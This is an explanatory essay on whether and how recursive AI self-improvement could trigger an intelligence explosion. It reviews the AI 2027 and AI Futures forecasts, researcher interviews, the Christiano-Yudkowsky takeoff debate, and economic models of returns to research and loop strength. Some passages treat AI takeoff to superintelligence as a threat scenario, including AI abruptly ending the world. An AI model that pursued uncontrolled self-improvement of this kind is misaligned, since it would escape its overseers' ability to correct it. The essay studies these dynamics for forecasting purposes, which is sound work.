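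They found the agreement between 26 and 24 surprising, but the two estimates are not independent. Both use the factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The coder's multiplier is also doubtful because it relies on a method they rejected for the researcher. They acknowledge this is a reason to expect a number below 5.

The multiplier of 250 comes from the same eight people. Kokotajlo and Lifland infer from their answers that a company would progress 3.25 times as fast if all its researchers had the judgement of its best one instead of median judgement. The superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10. For superintelligence, they multiply by a further 8, which is mostly a guess.

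Nineteen years of human-only research would take about four months if AI sped up the work by a factor that rose from 25 to 250 over that period. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, the forecast's median dates would be July 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher, November 2027 for the superintelligent AI researcher and April 2028 for superintelligence. These dates are extremely uncertain. The 80% range for the last gap runs from 2.4 to a million years of human-only research, and the range for the date of superintelligence extends beyond 2100.

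### Why judgement counts for more than coding

Once a superhuman coder has made coding almost instant, further improvements in coding barely help, because an AI company still has to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. Better research taste, or judgement about which experiments to run, has no such limit. If an AI picks experiments that are three times as valuable, the company gets three times the progress from the same chips.

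Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that AI could speed up research beyond the limit implied by Amdahl's law, the principle that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits the whole. If coding and running experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, the law implies that research can go at most twice as fast. But progress could more than double if AI chooses much better experiments, because each experiment would contribute more.

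This reply also weakens the strict case for full automation as the trigger. If people still ran the experiments by hand but AI kept getting better at choosing them, progress could keep accelerating. The kind of work people still did would then matter more than whether they did any. A company that needed people only to supervise routine engineering could be much closer to a takeoff than one that needed them to choose every research direction.

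Research taste can do this only if AI can become much better at it than the best humans. Kokotajlo and Lifland believe that AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the top researchers at selecting experiments. Their evidence is that ability among human researchers seems to have a long upper tail and that companies pay their best researchers a great deal. That supports a sizeable gap between good and excellent researchers, but it is weak evidence of how far AI could surpass the best of them.

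They expect coding to come first because there is more data to learn from and a program can test the result. How long judgement would take to follow depends on what the first superhuman coder lacks. They see a 15% chance that it is already a superhuman researcher, a 55% chance that it needs only new training exercises (such as predicting the results of experiments), and a 30% chance that it needs a scientific advance, for instance in learning from less data.

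Erdil and Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, object that AI research requires such a broad set of abilities that AI might master it only after most other jobs. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree that it requires broad abilities, but they expect companies to automate it early anyway, because companies have strong incentives and good access to data, and because the work is mostly cognitive.

### The later model and its dates

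In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this forecast with the *AI Futures Model*, which has three stages. The first ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human's research taste and makes all human researchers obsolete. In the third, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence or the process fizzles out.

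In the model, AI counts as superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional at virtually all cognitive tasks. An earlier milestone is AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually everything, which the group now treats as artificial general intelligence (AGI).

Research taste has an even larger role in this model. In its fastest takeoffs, improvements in taste alone are usually enough to make each doubling of capabilities quicker than the last. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. Coding matters less as experiments increasingly have to wait for chips. Lifland gave a 30% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. His estimates are higher than the model's results of 26% and 43%, partly because the model leaves out AI help with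 designing and making chips.

The December model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the AI 2027 model had, largely because the group had come to expect less help from AI before that point. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. It also gave a practical test for the milestone, which is whether the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

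In mid-2026, the AI Futures Project again moved its dates slightly earlier. It also introduced a simpler way to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, so uplift minus one is the gain due to AI. The method assumes that this gain grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2, that the gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive in roughly spring 2028. The group's full model puts the required uplift at 32, which would add three or four months.

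An uplift of 20 in coding is not comparable with the multiplier of 5 in AI 2027, which measures algorithmic progress.

Forecasts based on time horizons and on company revenue gave similar dates. Kokotajlo takes this as a reason for more confidence, but the same few people chose the inputs for all the forecasts, and the group acknowledges that its existing views may have influenced those choices. The group also compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual events and found that they had moved at roughly 70% to 90% of the predicted pace. At 75% of that pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, is more cautious and gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

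All these dates assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a pause or new regulation would delay them. The update also made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower, because the model now includes the time needed to train a new AI system before the company can benefit from better software.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They found people to invite through papers on self-improving AI, conference workshops and personal recommendations. Seven of the interviewees worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes.

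Seventeen of the 25 described a path much like the one in AI 2027, from coding assistants to AI that does research on its own. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and coming up with good ideas, and often expected the second to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already generate plenty of both.

When Field and colleagues asked what would show that rapid acceleration was near, coding ability came up most often, in eight interviews. One professor suggested a model that could write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Several people cited METR's time horizons, with 40 hours as a marker. If reports that recent models can finish a week's work are right, AI has roughly reached that one. Other suggestions were closer to full automation:

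- An AI system trains a fairly large model with very little human help.
- It proposes a new training method and shows that the method works on a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).
- It makes researchers ten times as productive.
- It can judge research ideas in a field it wasn't trained on.

One company researcher described a "bootstrapping level" that AI has to reach before it can improve itself. AI at that level could, among other things, evaluate its own answers, and human time would no longer limit progress. This is close to Eth and Davidson's argument but puts the threshold at a particular skill.

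Nearly everyone interviewed accepted that an intelligence explosion was possible. Field and colleagues write in one place that all but one participant acknowledged the possibility of autonomous improvement, and in another that two clearly dismissed the idea. But in 16 of the 25 interviews, participants doubted that growth would be explosive, citing technical constraints. Participants named compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five.

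Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. Company researchers regularly discussed these scenarios at work, and their leaders encouraged it. Some academics described a culture that rewards scepticism, where raising the subject could make a researcher look like "a bit of a crackpot".

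It is hard to tell from this disagreement which group is right. Company researchers see the newest systems first and have watched AI overcome supposed limits before. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also benefit from investors' excitement. The sample is also biased, since many participants had published on self-improving AI or were recommended because they had thought about it.

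The interviews also support a threshold at full automation less strongly than the near-agreement suggests. Field and colleagues defined automated AI research much more loosely than Eth and Davidson, counting any AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. Someone could expect AI to meet that definition, and even expect an explosion eventually, without thinking that anything special happens when AI takes over the last human task. One company researcher rejected the "all or nothing view" and expected automation to feel like a gradually growing supply of labour.

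## The view that no single capability level is the trigger

If automation acts like a gradually growing supply of labour, AI research may speed up a little with every improvement in AI, and no particular skill will mark the start of a takeoff. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued since 2018 that the build-up would be gradual in this way. Researchers who model the feedback loop mathematically find a sharp threshold in the strength of the loop. Acceleration sustains itself once each gain in capability brings enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. AI systems with very different abilities could meet that condition.

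### Christiano's case for a gradual build-up

Christiano expects a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. This is still fast by current standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year and the world economy now grows at roughly 3%. The research group AI Impacts compares this definition with those of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries and a fast one as one that lasts minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff mostly fits Bostrom's middle category, which lasts months or years.

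Christiano argues in *Arguments about fast takeoff* that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good version, and that a somewhat worse version of a powerful general AI would have almost as big an impact. If both are true, the weaker AI comes first and transforms the world before the stronger one exists. He thinks this argument has a great historical track record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

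Applied to self-improvement, the argument implies that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Suppose people working alone need a year to double the performance of AI systems. Christiano thinks the first AI to take over from them would not double it in a week, because a weaker AI that needed nine months would already have been faster than the people and would have taken over earlier. So when AI overtakes human researchers, it should be working at about their pace. Progress can still become explosive from there if each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last.

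This reasoning assumes that companies start using each AI as soon as it is useful. Christiano accepts that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and then one day started. A long ban on automated AI research could therefore make an eventual takeoff more abrupt if AI kept improving during the ban.

### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump

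Yudkowsky defended the opposite view in late 2008, in a long exchange with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued about how likely a sudden takeoff, or "FOOM", was, and debated it again in person in June 2011. Hanson expected many separate improvements to produce fairly smooth progress, without one system suddenly getting far ahead of the others. Christiano later became the main defender of gradual progress and argued with Yudkowsky in 2021. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

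Much of the dispute concerns why only humans build nuclear power plants when chimpanzees have closely similar brains. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can make a mind vastly more general, and that AI developers could come across such a change. Christiano considers this the best argument for a fast takeoff but still a weak one. He argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so they are much worse at it than a brain of that quality could be, whereas developers try to make every AI system as useful as they can. Yudkowsky replies that the leap happened regardless of what evolution was selecting for, so designs that produce such leaps must exist.

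Christiano also rejects the idea that general AI depends on one missing insight, since he sees no reason to expect one. He expects AI to be able to learn anything, given enough time, well before it transforms the world, although some suggest that AI will improve radically once it has that ability.

Yudkowsky's most important objection for RSI is that a small improvement could start runaway growth, even without the discovery of a missing insight. A reactor in which each neutron produces 0.999 further neutrons is almost identical to one in which each produces 1.001, but the reaction settles down in the first and keeps growing in the second. He argues that a mediocre self-improver may always come before a great one, but perhaps by only a month or an hour. He also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep weaker AI from visibly affecting economic growth. World output could then stay on trend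 until AI abruptly ended the world, so Christiano's test would give no warning.

So far, coding assistants have developed much as Christiano predicted. In 2021 he expected poor assistants, then slightly better ones, to speed up coding a great deal before any takeoff. AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic, a share it reached over many releases. This is evidence against AI going from useless to superhuman at research in a single step. But it does not answer the reactor objection, because the neutron count in Chicago also rose gradually several times before the reaction became self-sustaining.

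### Davidson's fast but continuous takeoff

Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, assumes that capabilities rise continuously as training compute grows and algorithms improve. Davidson measures takeoff as the time between AI being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and being able to do 100%. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay about the report, says he predicts this will take about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The essay compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, which is terrifying even though the slope has no sudden drop.

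In this model, AI speeds up its own development more and more as it improves. Early systems such as OpenAI's coding model Codex help a little, systems that can predict good settings for a training run help more, and autonomous systems near the human level do the vast majority of the research. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains that the early stages therefore take slightly less time than a simple extrapolation would suggest, and the late stages take much less.

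Smooth automation can still produce a steep acceleration. The calculation that gave a 20-fold speed-up when AI did 95% of the research instantly gives these results for smaller shares:

| Share of research AI does | Research speed compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |

Moving from 80% to 90% automation adds more speed than all the automation before it. Someone watching research speed might conclude that AI had crossed a threshold at about 85%, although nothing special happened there. Davidson likewise uses 20% and 100% to time a takeoff, but neither level triggers it. The calculation also fits much of the case for full automation as the trigger, since most of the speed-up comes when people have little left to do.

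### When a loop sustains itself

Acceleration could still depend on growing supplies of chips and staff. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition under which it would continue even if those supplies stopped growing. They start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which researchers add to a stock of knowledge.

Suppose algorithmic efficiency is 100 and research adds 50 a year, so efficiency grows by 50% a year. When it reaches 200, research must add 100 a year to maintain 50% growth, and more than 100 for growth to accelerate. In general, growth accelerates if a 1% rise in efficiency increases the amount that research adds each year by more than 1%.

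Economists call this kind of relationship an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. With the number of researchers and all compute fixed, three elasticities determine whether growth accelerates:

- *Existing efficiency to new discoveries.* Past discoveries can provide better tools for research, but they also use up the easy ideas. This elasticity combines both effects.
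- *Capability to new discoveries.* This is how much more research adds each year when the AI helping with it becomes 1% more capable.
- *Efficiency to capability.* This is how much more capable AI becomes when efficiency rises by 1% and training compute stays the same.

A rise in efficiency affects new discoveries directly, through the elasticity at the top of the list. It also makes AI more capable, and more capable AI makes more discoveries. Since this indirect effect passes through two links, their strengths multiply. Adding the direct effect gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

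(existing efficiency → new discoveries) + (capability → new discoveries) × (efficiency → capability) > 1

If the total is exactly one, efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. Below one, growth slows.

Jones's original model includes only the direct effect. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found this effect to be well below one, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find that the direct effect alone is too weak.

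AI could supply the rest. Suppose the direct effect is 0.3, a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds 0.3% to discoveries. The total is 0.3 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9, which is below 1, so growth slows. If AI becomes somewhat more useful to researchers and the 0.3% rises to 0.4%, the total is 1.1, which is above 1, and growth accelerates. AI needn't gain any new skill for this to happen, since a company could reorganise its work so that researchers benefit more from the AI they already have.

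### How close the loop is to the line

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI agents into one quantity, research effort. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. The condition then becomes

returns to research × (ECI point → research effort) × (efficiency → ECI points) > 1

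Returns to research (r) is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to one. They estimate the strength of the link from efficiency to ECI points at about 6.5, based on how ECI scores vary with training compute across models, so one more ECI point takes roughly 15% more efficiency.

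If r is one, research effort must rise by 15% after a 15% gain in efficiency to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. For acceleration to sustain itself, each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

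The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with Claude Code in February 2025. Studies at the time hadn't conclusively shown any gain in engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff have since estimated that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.6.

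Even 9% per ECI point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and it measures only people's work, while research also needs experiments. Under Greenblatt's rule of thumb for fixed compute, a fourfold labour uplift makes research about 2.1 times as fast, or 5% faster per ECI point.

But 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight points had each raised productivity by 4% and the last eight by 14%, productivity would still have risen about fourfold. The newest models would then be almost at the threshold, even though the average was well below it.

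The threshold itself also depends on how quickly efficiency has been improving. If research effort triples each year, the estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues collect imply quite different thresholds:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 14% |
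| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

Under the tenfold estimate, 9% per point would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but 5% would not. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year, since OpenAI has greatly increased the compute it uses for coding agents. That would lower r and raise the threshold. The calibration is therefore better evidence that the loop is within a factor of a few of the threshold than that it is below it. Naam disputes even this, estimating that the loop is far too weak.

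Revenue could make up part of a shortfall. In a larger version of the model, the strengths of the revenue loop and the core loop add together, so if the core loop is at 0.6, revenue would have to supply another 0.4 to reach 1. Acceleration would then depend on growing compute, so it would not be self-sustaining in the sense used here, although revenue from AI would fund that growth.

### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

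The elasticities can also fall after the loop exceeds one, which makes the acceleration temporary. When two processes each use half the compute, doubling the efficiency of one raises overall efficiency by 33%, but taking it from 10 times its original efficiency to 100 times adds only 9%. The loop might exceed one at first and drop below it once the other process uses most of the compute.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help less with designing better networks than with speeding up finished models, because testing a design may require a large training run.

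METR tested how well AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. Based on METR's interviews with human contributors, their labour costs about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. A growth spurt would look like this on a small scale. However, the agents' results come from a single run, and a different model might have got further.

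The loop could also accelerate without AI getting much better at most jobs, because it relies only on the skills that lead to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities. Broad capabilities, which are useful across the economy, do not accelerate unless better algorithms keep improving them at a similar rate. A shortage of data about other kinds of work could prevent that. AI might then make rapid breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but progress slowly in messier fields.

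Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. Christiano's test could easily miss narrow acceleration, because output might not grow much faster. Narrow acceleration could also turn into broad acceleration, for example if an AI system trying to raise a benchmark score discovered how to learn new tasks from very little data.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

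Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, treats an improvement in AI somewhat like an infection that may or may not spread. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number R, which determines whether a small gain grows or fades over successive rounds of AI development:

R = gain × closure / hardening

*Gain* is how much a step up in AI's research ability would raise later research productivity if nothing got in the way. *Closure* is the fraction of this gain that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. *Hardening* is how much more difficult further progress becomes with each step.

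If R is 0.6, each round passes on 0.6 of its gain, and the total approaches a limit:

1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

The feedback loop in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration also has a strength of about 0.6. In their model, extra research effort that would raise efficiency by 1% without feedback would eventually raise it by about 2.5% with feedback. Feedback of this strength is valuable but can't sustain itself.

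If R is 1.2, each round's gain is larger than the last. The first ten rounds add up to 26 times the original gain and the first twenty to 187 times, and the total grows without limit. When R is close to 1, though, the early rounds look much the same whether it is above or below 1. Five rounds add up to 4.5 times the original gain when R is 0.95 and 5.5 times when it is 1.05. A company's R could therefore rise above 1 without the company noticing anything unusual for several generations of models.

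R can pass one at any capability level because it depends on the whole research process. Suppose two companies use the same model and its gain is 1.5 times the hardening. One company tests and adopts good ideas quickly, so 80% of the gain reaches its next model (a closure of 0.8) and R is 1.2. The other company's ideas wait for review or chips, so only 40% of the gain gets through and R is 0.6. Closure can be high with many people involved if they evaluate and use the AI's work efficiently, and it can be low in a fully autonomous system whose results keep failing tests.

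Fast progress doesn't imply that R is above one either. In Burtsev's basic model, more researchers or chips bring improvements sooner, but the remaining problems also get harder sooner, so R stays the same. Extra chips would raise R if they also increased closure or gain. The time an improvement takes to feed back into research also limits growth. If R is 1.2 and that takes half a year, a gain needs at least 1.9 years to double.

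Burtsev illustrates this with simulations that all start at the same capability level and differ only in gain. He assumes that current research methods have an upper limit, and he places AGI halfway to it and superintelligence at 80%. The starting values of R below follow from his other settings:

| Gain | R at the start | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
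| 0.5 | 0.13 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 3.75 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 3, R rises slightly above one for a while, then falls back below it well before AGI. With a gain of 0.5, R never comes close to one, but feedback still brings superintelligence forward by about 22 years. These dates are not forecasts. Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to match expert surveys. Nobody has measured the gains, so Burtsev picked values that would produce different outcomes.

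R eventually falls below one in every simulation because progress gets harder without limit as AI approaches the ceiling of current methods. A scientific breakthrough could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration.

Several companies may cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. Suppose each of two companies passes on 0.7 of a gain to its own next model and 0.4 to its rival's, through published research or departing staff. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they pass on 1.1 of each gain, which is enough. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, companies share so much that superintelligence follows AGI in 2.8 years, although none of them starts with an R above one on its own. A regulator who tested each company separately could miss that the group had crossed the threshold.

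### Whether the condition can predict a takeoff

To predict when AI development will meet the loop condition, forecasters would need to know how the elasticities change as AI improves. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that there is almost no evidence on the most important one, the effect of capability on research effort. They want AI companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research. They also propose randomised trials to measure how much more researchers achieve with a more capable model. With such data, forecasters could use the condition to warn of a takeoff before it happens.

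A forecast would still need a theory of why the loop strengthens. That theory would probably involve capability levels, because how much a better model adds to research depends largely on which research tasks it can do and how well. The AI Futures Model, which ties acceleration to AI's research taste, is an attempt at such a theory. The loop view rules out a single threshold that applies to every company at all times, but a particular company could still have its own. If its chips, staff and procedures stayed the same, its loop's gain might well pass one at some capability level.

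Christiano's version would be proved wrong if world output doubled in one year without an earlier doubling over four years, but the takeoff would be well under way by the time anyone could check.

Burtsev suggests watching whether each increase in AI's research ability becomes more effective at producing the next. This is difficult in practice. Over one ECI point, an observer would have to distinguish a 9% productivity gain from a 15% one, when estimates of the time AI saves differ several-fold even among METR's staff. Over 16 points, the difference is easier to see because the gains would be about fourfold and ninefold, but the observer could miss a crossing partway through.

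## The view that diminishing returns would end the acceleration

Many sceptics accept that AI may one day do all of AI research, but they expect the resulting burst of progress to fade, because researchers find the easy ideas first and each later advance takes more work. Whether they are right depends on how quickly the work needed for each advance grows compared with the automated workforce.

### Why progress takes more and more researchers

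The best-known evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the pace of technological progress with the number of researchers behind it. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. But keeping up that pace in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists found the same pattern in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole.

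The returns to chip research were still high. Chip density doubled every two years for four decades, or 20 times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is just over four doublings. So density doubled almost five times for each doubling in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson cite similar figures for computing power per dollar, which doubled five to seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, though they warn that these figures may be somewhat too high.

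Chip progress never led to runaway acceleration because denser chips didn't supply more chip designers, so companies had to hire them. By contrast, an AI company that has automated its research can run more AI researchers on the same chips as its AI becomes more efficient. Sceptics therefore need to argue that AI research gets harder faster than this workforce grows, not just that ideas get harder to find.

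### Why the dividing line is one

In Eth and Davidson's toy model, the dividing line between accelerating and slowing progress is a return to research (r) of one, meaning that efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. A general formula shows how much r matters above and below that value.

To double efficiency once, a company must multiply its cumulative research by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. If AI does all the research and the workforce doubles along with efficiency, twice as many researchers share that work:

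time for a doubling ÷ time for the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

At r = 1, this ratio is one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that twice as many researchers do twice as much work.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings (32-fold) | Time for 10 doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Twice as long | 15.5 years | 511 years |
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 4.9 years | 27 years |
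| 1 | The same | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |

With r at 1.2, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.3, then 4.8, and infinitely many of them fit into about 55 months, which makes this an explosion in the strict sense.

The table leaves out the jump in the workforce when AI takes over, which causes the burst. Suppose full automation makes the research workforce ten times as large overnight, so that the first doubling of efficiency takes 18 days instead of six months. With r at 0.7, efficiency would double eight times in 17 months, a 256-fold gain, before a doubling again took longer than six months. With r at 0.5, it would double only four times, in nine months, before reaching that point.

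With r at 0.9, there would be 30 doublings over almost six years, a billionfold gain. AI methods would probably reach some limit long before that, so an r just below one could look much like an r just above it. If the acceleration does fade, the total gain could still be anywhere from modest to enormous.

### Estimates of r

Three researchers at Epoch AI, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, published estimates of r for several kinds of software in 2024. For computer vision, they compared how quickly the compute needed to train an image-recognition system had fallen with the growth in the number of researchers in the field. Eth and Davidson collect these results and add a rough one of their own for algorithms in general:

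| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Most of these are above one, but the range for computer vision, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant, runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much less reliable. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees, which may be only loosely related to how many people were improving those algorithms.

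Eth and Davidson then adjust for what these estimates leave out. Better training methods combine with other gains, such as better prompting or faster ways to run a finished model, which could as much as double r. New capabilities could plausibly double it again. Their best guess for r is 1 to 4 for AI software today, which they lower to between 0.5 and 2 for a company whose stock of chips has stopped growing.

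That range includes both a quick fade and a strict explosion. The adjustments are also judgement calls, and they are about as large as the differences between the measured values, so they could easily determine whether r falls above or below the threshold.

Later estimates of r are also close to one. Tadepalli's central figure for efficiency is 1.07 doublings per doubling of research effort, and the efficiency growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collect give an r of 0.8 to 2.1. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model of RSI in 2026. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, an essay on Noah Smith's economics blog Noahpinion, reports their conclusion that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That trend makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since r can still be above one, as it was for chips.

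The estimates are so uncertain partly because researchers had more and more compute during the period studied. Suppose efficiency triples in a year in which the number of researchers doubles. If researchers are the only input, r is about 1.6. But if experimental compute also quadruples and matters as much as researchers do, total research effort grows 2.8-fold and r is only about 1.1.

Each increase in compute may also have given researchers a new set of easy discoveries, because some methods work only at a scale that nobody could previously afford. Eth and Davidson point out that this would stop if the stock of chips stayed fixed.

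The estimate for computer vision also measures the compute needed to train a system, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one. These two amounts may fall at different rates. And a count of researchers doesn't show whether the average researcher got better or worse as the field grew.

Even the meaning of "doubling" depends on the measure. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen by a roughly constant amount each year. Progress is linear when measured by ratings, but a rating is the logarithm of a player's strength, so a program's odds of beating a given opponent have grown exponentially. People could therefore reach opposite conclusions about diminishing returns from the same games, depending on which measure they used.

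### When a loop explodes, speeds up or levels off

Ord examines which assumptions produce an explosion. He starts from Jones's model of innovation, in which

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most one and falls when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is larger when ideas become harder to find at a faster rate.

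If AI supplies all the labour and the chips stay fixed, L grows in proportion to A. The rate of improvement is then proportional to A^(1 + λ − β), and growth in the model explodes if that exponent is above one. Ord calls this exponent r. It differs from returns to research, which equal λ ÷ β in this model, but both exceed one only when λ is larger than β. For example, with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and returns to research are 1.2.

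This model assumes that every tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, a company has to design, train and deploy a new AI system before it can help. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*, and he proves that a loop with a fixed generation time can't reach infinity by any particular date.

Suppose each generation takes a year and adds the square of the current capability. Starting at 2, capability grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after four years. It remains finite after any number of years, but in the continuous version of the same rule it would reach infinity after six months.

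An explosion in the strict sense requires generation times to shrink quickly enough that their sum is finite. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet this condition because they never add up to more than two years, whereas the sum of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. If the times shrink quickly enough, an explosion occurs even if each generation adds only the same small amount of capability.

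Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign the software around itself in seconds, but this software accounts for only a small part of its research ability, and the gains would soon run out if the underlying model stayed the same. Improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

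The possible outcomes in his analysis are:

| Time per generation | Gain per generation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks towards zero fast enough | Adds up without limit | Explosion in the strict sense |
| Has a minimum | A growing percentage | Progress keeps accelerating but never reaches infinity |
| Has a minimum | A fixed percentage | Steady exponential growth, faster than before |
| Has a minimum | A fixed amount | Growth in a straight line |
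| Any | Shrinks to nothing near a ceiling | Plateau |

Ord finds it quite plausible that each generation would improve AI by a fixed percentage. Progress would then speed up while automation shortened each generation, settle at a much faster steady rate, and finally level off near some ceiling. For example, if each generation made AI 50% more capable and automation cut the generation time from a year to a month, yearly growth would rise from 1.5-fold to 130-fold and then stay there. The acceleration would have ended, as the sceptics predict, but a 130-fold gain each year would still be a takeoff by any ordinary standard.

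The ceiling could be well below the physical limits of intelligence. It might come from the type of AI that companies know how to build, or from a lack of training data on some subjects. Ord also points out that these models describe growth in efficiency, which doesn't necessarily improve every other ability. Even with unlimited compute, AI might stay worse than people at work that has no clear score to train on.

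Ord's results make an explosion hard to recognise in advance. Suppose a measure of AI capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the simplest models, rising growth rates like these mean that capability will reach infinity by a certain date. Ord shows that growth rates could keep rising this way forever without capability reaching infinity, and that no finite stretch of data can show which will happen. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

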